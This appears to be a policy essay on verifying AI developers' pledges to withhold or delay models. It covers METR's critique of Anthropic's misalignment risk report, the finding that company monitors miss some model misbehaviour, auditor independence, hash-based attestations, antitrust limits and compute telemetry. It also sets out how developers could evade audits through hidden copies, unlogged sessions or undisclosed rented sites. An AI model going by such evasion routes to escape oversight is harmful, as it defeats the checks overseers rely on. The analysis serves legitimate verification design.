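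METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed these reservations. The agreement will also soon be out of date, because the models keep getting more capable.

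Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report, and after reading them METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version could have made the monitoring look better than it was without containing a false statement. This is what one would fear from a company's report on its own restraint, and here three outsiders noticed it just by reading the full text.

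The reviewers had only what Anthropic had written down for them, so their method would not have revealed a model that Anthropic had left out of the private version as well as the public one. The finding about monitoring also matters for later audits, because if a company's monitors miss some misbehaviour by models, an auditor should be slow to treat a clean monitoring report as proof that nobody used a concealed model.

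In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential report was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup factor of just under two, and it allowed that the true figure might be higher than two. METR, which had more access, used private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

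METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk was low but that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July. Many proposed pledges would take effect at a threshold like this. If only the company sees the private figures, it can decide that it is just below the threshold. An auditor who has seen them can at least tell the other parties that the company was close to it.

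### What kind of access matters

Evaluators often ask for deeper access to the model itself. In a January 2026 paper on tests for dangerous capabilities, Charnock and others proposed three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers | Minimal |
| 2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some of the model's inner workings | Substantial |
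| 3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine the model fully, including its weights | Comprehensive |

They also consider testing time separately from access, because an evaluator with excellent access may still miss a dangerous capability in only three days of testing.

The scale fits safety testing well, but checking a pledge to withhold a model requires a different kind of access. Running a model does not change its weights, so an auditor could study them for months without learning who had used the model. The auditor could learn that from the permission records and logs, without ever sending the model a request. The companies could therefore reduce the risk of theft by giving an auditor very little access to the model itself, as long as they gave generous access to the records of its use.

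The auditor would need to try the model only if the company says that a model in heavy use is an older one. The auditor could then send both models the same few hundred questions and compare the answers. Anthropic or OpenAI could allow this on its own machines without handing over any weights.

### Who pays the auditor and who can remove it

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants.

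METR's recent work is some evidence that it isn't eager to please Anthropic, since it called the company's main safety argument far from adequate. But criticising an argument is easier than accusing a company, and people one knows there, of breaking a promise to its competitors. Neither METR nor any other evaluator has yet faced that test. Sensible precautions would be to let the rival company nominate a second auditor and to bar staff with close personal ties to people at the audited company from the case. OpenAI's protocols already include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

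Auditors' financial dependence on developers is the easiest problem to fix. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, so it doesn't need fees from any one developer.

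Goodfire's independence is easier to question. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. This doesn't make its research less valuable, but a competitor would have reason to worry about an auditor that OpenAI had considered buying.

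Donations have limits too, since donors may have their own interests and can stop giving. For a mutual pledge, the companies could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and an industry body could choose the auditors and pay them from that fund. No company could then reward a lenient auditor or cut off a strict one.

Dependence on access is harder to deal with, because even an unpaid evaluator wants to be invited back. Transluce hopes OpenAI will grant it broader access in 2027, which gives it a reason to be tactful even if nobody mentions the connection. Transluce's one good defence is that it will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

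The parties to a pledge could go further by appointing each auditor for a fixed term, say two years, and agreeing that a company breaks the pledge if it removes an auditor early or refuses to provide a listed record. A company would then gain little by removing an auditor who was about to find something. The law that Amodei has proposed would offer stronger protection, because it would require companies to admit embedded evaluators.

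Auditors are also short of people. METR has six at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. If six people each read one transcript a minute for eight hours a day, they would need almost nine years to read the 9.2 million that Anthropic's scan for break-ins flagged. Anthropic had Claude read them instead. An auditor would have to use a model too, preferably one from a different developer, since the model under audit is a poor choice for reviewing evidence about itself.

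A well-written pledge would reduce the work. An auditor who only has to establish whether anyone ran one named model in a two-week period can ignore nearly all of those transcripts. Firms that audit banks' computer systems also routinely compare accounts, permissions and logs, so they could do this work without the few people who understand frontier models. Those specialists would be needed only if the pledge allowed some internal uses and forbade others.

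## Reporting a finding to rivals without revealing secrets

Suppose an auditor audits Anthropic and finds that nobody used the new model between January 10 and January 24, except for the listed safety tests. OpenAI wants that result before it decides whether to keep waiting. But the auditor's evidence includes training records, permission lists and interviews, which could reveal a lot to OpenAI about how Anthropic builds models. The auditor has to send a conclusion that OpenAI can trust without seeing the evidence.

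The companies could inspect each other directly, without a go-between. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September Musk called for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies to test one another's models before release. That might work for a finished product, which competitors will soon be able to buy anyway, but it would work badly for a withheld model, because engineers who had read a competitor's logs would still remember them when they went back to their own jobs.

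### One auditor or several

If a single auditor inspects every company, rivals know that the same people applied the same method everywhere. METR could do this for Anthropic and OpenAI. But if one company stops trusting the auditor, the arrangement fails.

Alternatively, each company could have its own auditor, with all the auditors following a common standard. The standard would specify the records every auditor must read, the minimum number of surprise visits and the wording of the result. This arrangement is more likely for a larger group, since the six companies in the White House accord are each due to hire an auditor by the end of December. However, a company can choose the most lenient firm that qualifies, so the auditors could check part of each other's work by repeating it. For example, OpenAI's auditor might spend two days at Anthropic redoing the log comparison for dates of the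 auditor's choosing, and leave without taking any records.

### A sample attestation

An attestation is an auditor's signed statement that a defined condition held over a defined period, with the limits of the check stated. One for the imaginary January wait might read:

> We found no barred use of the system from January 10 to January 24, 2027. The system is the model that the company registered as number 7 on January 10, and every model trained from its weights. Every use is barred except the safety tests listed in the pledge. We compared usage logs with permission records on every computing cluster the company declared, searched the storage at its own data centres for unlisted copies, interviewed 25 staff of our choosing, and made three unannounced visits. The company did not let us search the storage at one rented data centre. We have high confidence that there was no barred use on the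 declared clusters, and moderate confidence that nobody ran a copy elsewhere.

A rival should probably start with the line about refused access in the auditor's report. The pledge should already list the places an auditor may search, so that everyone knows whether a refusal is a breach or a limit the parties accepted.

"High" and "moderate" mean different things to different people, and the difference affects how much a clean audit should reassure a rival. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 20% chance that Anthropic has cheated. A clean result lowers that to about 5% if the audit would have caught 80% of breaches, but only to about 15% if it would have caught 30%. Auditors could estimate their catch rate by having the company's board plant ten harmless breaches and counting how many the audit finds. The estimate would be somewhat too high, because a real cheat would try harder to hide a breach.

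The attestation leaves out the model's size, its test scores, the number of chips the tests used and the planned release date. It also omits the names of staff and projects, and any weakness in the company's monitoring that an attacker could exploit. If the auditor had found a breach, rivals would need to know how long it lasted and what kind of use it involved, but not what the research had discovered.

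Even from the first line, OpenAI could learn that Anthropic finished training a model by January 10. The auditors could hide this by reporting on a fixed schedule about every model the pledge covers, even when the company has none. A monthly schedule would protect the date quite well, but if a company cheated early in a 14-day wait, its rivals might not find out for several weeks.

### Sending every result at once

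If OpenAI receives Anthropic's audit result on Monday but OpenAI's own audit doesn't finish until Friday, OpenAI has four days in which only it knows the other company's result. It could use those days to get ahead or to decide how to present its own result, so each company would want the other to report first.

The companies can avoid this by releasing all the results together:

1. Every audit covers the same dates and ends on the same day.
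2. Each company gets two days to correct factual errors in its draft and point out secrets. It can't change the finding.
3. Each auditor sends a signed, encrypted report to a secretary whom all the companies accept.
4. At an agreed hour, the secretary releases the reports to everyone whose own report has arrived.

If a company's report is late, that company learns nothing about the others until the report arrives, and the others learn that it is late. Without this rule, one company could block everyone's results by stalling its auditor.

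The auditor shouldn't wait until the agreed time to report a serious breach. It could give the accused company a day to respond and then tell all the parties at once. Any right to delay publication, such as the one OpenAI has with its current assessors, would have to exclude these notices.

### Fixing the identity of a model or a log

A cryptographic hash prevents Anthropic from registering one model on January 10 and showing the auditor a different one when it returns on January 24. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one digit among a trillion weights gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from the hash to a large unknown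 file.

Anthropic could therefore compute the hash of its weights on January 10 and send it to OpenAI, which would learn nothing useful about the model. Two weeks later, the auditor would compute the hash of the file stored on Anthropic's premises. If the two hashes match, the file is the one Anthropic registered.

Logs keep growing, so they need a chain of hashes. At the end of each day, the company hashes that day's log together with the previous day's hash and sends the result to the auditor. If someone later deletes an entry from January 19, that day's hash and every later hash will no longer match. To change the log undetected, the company would have to replace hashes that the auditor already holds.

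The same method can help the auditors report simultaneously if the companies can't agree on a secretary. Each auditor first sends the hash of its report, and the auditors send the reports themselves only after all the hashes have arrived. Nobody can then alter a finding after reading a rival's. A standard report has very few possible wordings, though, so a rival could hash each of them and see which one matches. To prevent this, each auditor has to add a long random number to its report before hashing it, and reveal the number later.

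A hash can't show that no other model exists. If Anthropic registered one model and secretly used a second, every hash would match, so the auditor still has to search for unlisted models. A hash also can't show that a log was accurate when the company hashed it, since an employee could leave out a session before the day's hash goes to the auditor. And a mismatch proves very little about how different two models are, because a minute of extra training changes the hash as much as a year would.

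### A yes or no without the data

An information barrier reduces how much a rival has to trust the auditor or the company. The idea comes from arms control, where inspectors wanted to confirm that a container held a nuclear warhead without learning the warhead's secret design. Researchers built a closed system that measured the container's radiation and showed the inspector only a green or red light.

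If Anthropic pledged to run a registered model only in listed tests, a program on an isolated machine at Anthropic could search the usage logs for any other use of the model and print "yes" or "no". OpenAI's engineers could examine the program beforehand but would never see the logs.

Anthropic needs to know that the machine won't leak anything beyond its answer, and OpenAI needs to know that Anthropic hasn't rigged it to print "no". They could start with several identical machines and let OpenAI choose at random which one processes the logs and which ones OpenAI's engineers take apart. The engineers would not examine the machine that processed the logs, since it might still hold some of the data.

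The parties also have to agree on the questions in advance, because a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. Twenty answers can identify one possibility out of about a million. If OpenAI could keep asking whether the model scored above 60%, 70% or 80%, it would soon know the score.

An information barrier works well for a question like "Did anyone run this model on January 19?" but badly for one that requires judgement, like "Was this work capability research?" It also fails if the logs are false, so the hashes and surprise visits are still needed.

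### Checking that a test was authentic

Some pledges depend on a test result. For example, a company might agree to withhold only models that score above an agreed threshold, and could then escape the pledge by testing a weaker model and reporting that score. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss how two countries could trust tests of each other's models. They identify three problems: ensuring that the evaluator tests the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and using tests that measure what matters.

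One proposed safeguard is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner should be unable to look into or alter. Some Nvidia AI chips already offer a version of this. The two sides approve a testing program, and the hardware runs only that program, which keeps the weights hidden from the evaluator and the test questions hidden from the developer. The hardware can also hash the loaded program and weights and sign the hash with a key stored inside it, so that someone elsewhere can check what ran.

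To show that the right model was tested, Scher and Thiergart propose checking that the code and weights in the test match those in deployment or training. A withheld model can only be checked against training, because there is no product to compare it with. The auditor would register the model's hash when training ends and require the same hash at the test.

They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. A company trying to fool a competitor would usually have fewer resources than a government, although a frontier developer owns the machines and employs very good engineers. Physical access can often make up for missing technology, in their view, and an auditor who already works in the building has that access.

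Scher and Thiergart also consider having an AI system that both sides trust do the evaluation and reveal only its conclusion. In principle, it could answer the vaguer question of whether some work was capability research. But they think this depends on favourable progress in AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI would each have an obvious reason to object to the other's model as judge.

These measures don't solve the third problem, which is that an authentic test can still miss a dangerous ability. The science of evaluation was at an early stage when they wrote. The attestation should therefore name the test and state whether the model crossed the threshold, without calling the model safe.

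### What rivals may tell each other

Competition (antitrust) law restricts what competitors can agree on and what they can tell each other. In 2000 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies considered it riskier to share information about prices, output, costs and strategy than less sensitive information, current and future plans than historical information, and one company's figures than combined figures. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

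The old reasoning is still a useful guide to what worries enforcers. Applied to a pledge, it gives roughly this ranking:

| What a rival would learn | Risk | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Planned prices and release dates | Very high, because rivals could coordinate their sales | Leave them out |
| Planned training runs and chip purchases | High, because they reveal strategy and future output | Whether a run exceeded the agreed limit |
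| Test scores of an unreleased model | High, because rivals could adjust their own plans | Whether the model crossed the agreed threshold |
| Whether a company kept its pledge in a past period | Lower, if the pledge itself is lawful | A standard attestation from an auditor |
| A security flaw that affects everyone | Low | Share the technical details needed to fix it |

An attestation has the advantage of describing the past. But it has to name one company, because OpenAI would learn nothing useful from hearing that the industry as a whole had kept 90% of its promises.

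An independent auditor keeps sensitive details away from competitors' staff, but it doesn't make every exchange legal, as a long-running American case shows. The Justice Department accused RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, of using landlords' confidential data to help them avoid competing on rent. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the department has reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord. A department official also urged companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. Companies that share an auditor could likewise write down what data the auditor receives and what it may send to whom.

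The European precedent is more awkward. In 2015 the EU's highest court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consulting firm that had organised meetings for a cartel of chemical producers and supplied them with sales data, though it didn't make or sell the chemicals. Cartels often collapse because members cheat in secret, so an outsider who helps expose cheating makes a cartel stronger. An auditor that checks mutual restraint among AI companies does much the same job, so its legal position depends heavily on whether the restraint is lawful.

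### Whether the companies need an exemption

Amodei thinks some coordination between companies would need government support. Altman has said OpenAI can start on safety without an antitrust exemption, though ABC News reports that he would also welcome a federal framework for safety standards.

These positions are compatible because they are mostly about different acts. OpenAI can hold back its own model, hire an auditor and publish the result without agreeing on anything with Anthropic. The legal risk rises when each company promises to slow down if the other does too, which is unfortunately the kind of promise that mutual restraint needs.

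In the United States, judges treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal without considering their benefits. They assess most others under the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits to it. Safety may not count as such a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional society had barred its members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Supreme Court held that this could not justify the ban.

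One expert cites that case in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), for which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel whether AI companies that coordinate on safety need special protection. Most published answers opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would help. Some respondents thought existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation. Others pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. One respondent preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives.

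Several of the experts recommended business review letters. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. It seems sensible for the companies to request a letter about a specific attestation scheme. Miller, a lawyer writing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than one would expect from the argument over a waiver.

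But a letter doesn't stop private parties from suing. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes one such suit, reported nine days after Amodei's essay. It claims that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. This is only an allegation, and public statements of support are not necessarily an agreement. A signed pledge with a shared auditor would give the plaintiffs much stronger evidence of one.

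Congress could pass an exemption that protects the companies from such suits, but its prospects are uncertain. The companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The administration has shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

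Some officials have been more open to possible safety collaborations. In Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior American official says enforcers need to hear more about them before deciding whether they are a problem. But an American exemption would not bind the European Commission.

A law imposing the waiting period on every frontier developer would probably be better. Companies would then be obeying the government rather than an agreement with each other, and the government could set the rules for telling competitors the results. Until such a law exists, the safest course is for each company to make its own unconditional pledge and have its auditor publish the attestation to everyone. The company would give up the right to resume work when a rival cheats, though if the pledge were short, it could decline to renew it.

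### The proposed standards body

Somebody has to write the common standard that auditors would apply. In July, Hassabis proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American securities brokers regulate themselves. Rubio-Licht quotes his call for a "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" approach to testing frontier models. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that his proposal prompted talks among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which began before Amodei published his essay. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

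The three companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The fullest account of its planned work is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The body would support outside tests before deployment, certify auditors, write rules for reporting incidents, and spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself, or how it would share that work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

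Certification would be especially useful for verification because a rival could rely on an auditor it had not chosen, but it could also create new conflicts of interest. 李 lists Beth Barnes, who heads METR, among the people the group considered as scientific advisers, though it had not approached everyone on the list. If she took the post, she should not help certify METR or its competitors.

American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it. The plan seems to lack both features. FINRA can also fine and expel its members. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They then decided to go ahead without federal oversight,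 and had not set out any enforcement powers.

According to 李, the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, are not expected to be in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry fear the body will become a barrier to competitors who had no say in its rules. That concern would be easier to answer if membership were open and outsiders held some of the votes.

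In September the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but they had not announced a launch by early December. The regular meetings under the White House accord also include Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and could do some of the proposed body's work. The new body's reported functions do not include telling one member whether another has kept a pledge. The companies could add this function fairly easily by adopting a standard attestation and making the body the secretary that releases the results.

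## What chips, power and computing records show

An auditor who relies on a company's own records can miss a copy of a model in an undisclosed rented data centre. Computing evidence is harder for the company to control because every model runs on chips that someone has to buy or rent and supply with electricity. This leaves traces with suppliers, power companies and landlords as well as in the company's own files. Compute telemetry means records and measurements of chips, power, network traffic and workloads that show how a company uses its computing capacity.

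A rival might hope to learn from chips, power use and computing records whether a company has carried out a large training run, is running models on a large scale, or is using one particular model. The last is by far the hardest to establish, but it is what a rival would need to know to verify a pledge not to use a finished system.

### Satellite images and electricity

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates the size of large data centres, mostly from public evidence. Analysts find the cooling equipment in satellite images, count and measure the fans, and work out how much heat the equipment can remove. From this they estimate how much power the computers inside can use. They compare the result with permits for backup generators, company statements and sometimes drone footage, which helps to show whether a site is operating.

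The method can be very accurate. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and their estimate almost exactly matched the cooling capacity in a permit document. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first misidentified the type of cooling and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Outsiders can estimate a data center's capacity without the owner's cooperation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's giant site in Memphis, Tennessee. Companies can also buy this sort of evidence about competitors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model to businesses.

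Epoch's database is missing many sites. Epoch estimates that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, but the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Data centres below 100 megawatts are harder to find, and Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

A more basic limitation is that the images show a site's capacity, not how it is used. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946. These figures are the power that the computing equipment can draw, and a site may draw less. A site might be training one large model, answering customers' questions or standing half idle. The images are also infrequent. In August, Epoch's page on Colossus 2 listed five high-resolution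 images, the latest from June 23, so nobody could have used them to check a 14-day wait.

Hourly meter readings from the electricity supplier would be more useful, if the company shared them with an auditor. A sudden jump could show that a large computing job had started. But a site already busy with customers' requests could switch to training without much change in its total consumption.

Satellite and power evidence can show that a company has enough capacity for a large training run, and construction gives months of warning that it will soon have more. This evidence can't show whether the run took place or which model the company is using.

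### Chip sales and cloud bills

Chip sales and spending provide a second estimate of computing capacity. Analysts usually express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from OpenAI's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and uses Nvidia's sales to work out which chips that power was probably running. The result is about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million.

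The two figures are close, but the uncertainty is large. Epoch's 90% range for the first runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, so OpenAI could have nearly a million more than a rival thought, and both numbers would fall within the range.

Rivals already make estimates like these. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch suggests several explanations for the gap, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year, and it allows for extra error because OpenAI may be biased about a competitor. Estimates this uncertain about a company's total capacity will not reveal a small secret project.

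A cloud provider's records are far better evidence. The provider knows which customer has which chips and for how long. Epoch AI notes that outside companies own virtually all the capacity OpenAI and Anthropic use. If a customer reserves 100,000 closely linked chips for six weeks, the provider has good reason to suspect a training run. The provider would also know that a customer was running models on a large scale, but the bill normally wouldn't show which models.

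Some of these landlords also compete with their tenants. Anthropic rents capacity from Google. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic also agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of SpaceX's older Memphis site. Since Anthropic is the only user there, SpaceX can presumably read Anthropic's electricity use from the meter. Anthropic would have good reason to object if that information reached the people training SpaceX's models, so landlords should send their records to the auditor and keep them from their own AI staff.

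### A training run and an internal use compared

This kind of evidence suits some pledges better than others. A rough calculation shows why by comparing a large training run at Colossus 2 with modest internal use of a finished model at the same site. The power figure comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing at the site | 946 megawatts | Epoch AI's estimate |
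| Power per H100-equivalent | 1.4 kilowatts | Assumption, close to Epoch's figure for an H100 and its share of other equipment |
| Top speed of each chip | 10¹⁵ operations per second | Assumption |
| Share of top speed achieved in training | 40% | Assumption |
| Size of the training run | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Assumption |
| Chips running the finished model | 2,000 | Assumption |

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 946 megawatts can power about 675,000 chips. Running at 40% of top speed, they perform a total of 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations per second, so the training run would occupy the whole site for about 21 days. The internal use takes about 0.3% of the site and draws 2.8 megawatts.

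The assumed training run is realistic. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes Epoch's data, lists a run of about this size for xAI's Grok 4. The assumption about power per chip is less realistic, because Colossus 2 has newer chips that do more work per watt. Epoch estimates that the site has the equivalent of 1.112 million H100s. At that capacity, the run would shorten to about 13 days and the internal use would fall to about 0.2% of the site. If the run also used 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise, it could take about a week.

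Under any of these assumptions, training the model takes far more computing than using it for research. The 2,000 chips would need about 20 years to complete the training run, but they could still do a great deal of research with a finished model. If each chip could run five AI agents, the 2,000 chips could run 10,000, as many as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Outside estimates are far too imprecise to detect the 2.8 megawatts that the entire internal use draws. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which for Colossus 2 means between about 680 and 1,320 megawatts. According to its *AI data centers updates*, Epoch lowered its estimate for the Huawei site from 184 to 170 megawatts in November, a correction five times as large as the internal use.

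Better meters wouldn't solve the problem, because a rival could know the exact totals for the whole company and still have no evidence of a breach. If staff switched the 2,000 chips from an older model to the withheld one, the site's power consumption might hardly change, and the chip count and cloud bill would stay the same.

Computing evidence is therefore much better for checking a pledge not to train a large new model than a pledge not to use a finished one. A large training run needs a huge number of chips for days or weeks, so cloud providers and inspectors have a good chance of noticing it. They could help verify Anthropic's delay of a training run, but could do much less to verify its 14-day wait unless they could also examine the work itself.

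### Training that is harder to see

The comparison is with a very large run, but a company can also improve a model in other ways, such as reinforcement learning. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into having the model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use. measuredai reports in *xAI's Colossus Cluster* that the coding company Cursor trained its Composer model this way on Colossus 2, where it was one of several tenants. An outside observer would have found it very hard to tell this training apart from the tenants' other work.

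Scher and Thiergart wrote mainly about pretraining, and they accept that future agreements may also need to cover later training and everyday use. Verifying a pledge to stop all training would require much more detailed evidence than verifying a pledge to avoid any single run above an agreed size.

Smaller pretraining runs are also harder to detect, though they are still large. Epoch's republished figures put GPT-5 at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a sixth of the figure for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the later and stronger model. A limit set just below GPT-4.5's figure would have missed GPT-5. On the assumptions above, a run the size of GPT-5's would take the whole site less than three days, or a tenth of it about 27 days. But it would take 2,000 chips about two and a half years, so a company could not fit it into the computing it uses for ordinary internal work.

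A company could, however, spread the training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in different places may be able to train a large model together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. An auditor checking a company's pledge would therefore need to know about every site the company uses.

A fixed limit weakens over time as computing capacity grows and methods become more efficient. Epoch AI has found that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a site 14 months from now could finish the 21-day run in about five days. Better algorithms also let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations. The parties would have to lower the limit regularly, and it would then cover a growing number of ordinary projects.

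Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that limiting computing cannot hold back a given ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced work and give everybody else time to prepare. Companies want something close to this from a pacing agreement, which is meant to last for months.

When a company rents computing capacity, it is hard to know which sites to check. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. Anthropic gained the use of all of Colossus 1 through one agreement. Colossus 1 has about 276,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete the example run in about 52 days, but a list of Anthropic's sites from the month before the agreement would have left it out. A pledge should therefore require the company to tell its auditor about new rental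 contracts within days, and allow the auditor to confirm them with the cloud providers.

Computing evidence therefore works well for checking a promise not to start a large pretraining run, but much less well for checking a promise not to improve a model in any way.

### Measurements inside the data centre

Baker and colleagues provide the most systematic account of what inspectors could do with access to the machines. They wrote for governments, and assume that each party confidentially declares its data centres and what it uses them for. An inspector then has to establish four things:

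1. The company did the work it declared.
2. That work obeyed the rules.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no hidden data centres or large hidden collections of chips.

A cheat will choose whichever of these checks is weakest, so excellent monitoring of known sites is of little use if the company can rent another one in secret. The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points independently:

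- **Security features on AI chips.** The chips could sign records of which code and data produced a result.
- **Network taps.** Devices would record a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and inspectors would compare it with the declared work.
- **Power and other sensors.** Inspectors would look for chips that use more electricity than the declared work needs, or that seem to do it too slowly.
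- **Whistleblower programmes.** Staff could report violations to inspectors through a confidential channel.
- **Staff interviews.** Inspectors would look for inconsistencies between different people's accounts.
- **National intelligence.** Governments would use their spies and electronic surveillance.

A company can't lawfully spy on its competitors, so it can't use the last layer. The other layers could work between companies, but the smallest violation they could detect varies greatly. Baker and colleagues designed the scheme for activity that uses thousands of chips over several months. The example with 2,000 chips for 14 days is well below that.

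Baker and colleagues think power sensors would probably miss small-scale use, because it could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Methods that rely on staff are also weak here, because a handful of engineers can run a finished model. A large secret training project would have many more potential whistleblowers, since the published list of contributors to Google's Gemini has 1,254 names. They think only the chip features and network taps might be able to check small-scale use.

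Taps and on-chip security features both have serious technical problems. Taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the inspector has the key, and the strongest versions need newly designed hardware next to the chips. Security features on chips would give the clearest view of the work, but people keep finding ways around them. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel. If a flaw is in the hardware, the owner may have to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

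### Telling training from use

Inspectors may be able to recognise a training run from broad measurements such as power consumption, without seeing the company's code. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when a government is trying to disguise the work, but more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code and can learn what each kind of work looks like.

The paper also proposes making large training runs impractical on certain machines. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data to keep their copies of the model in sync. A group of chips that is only writing answers needs to send very little text outside the group. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips, but only slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart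 think engineers could set this up with small changes to existing equipment and no access to code.

This looks like one of the more practical ideas in the literature for verifying a pledge to delay a training run. It does not help verify a pledge not to use a finished model, because it is designed to leave the company free to run models.

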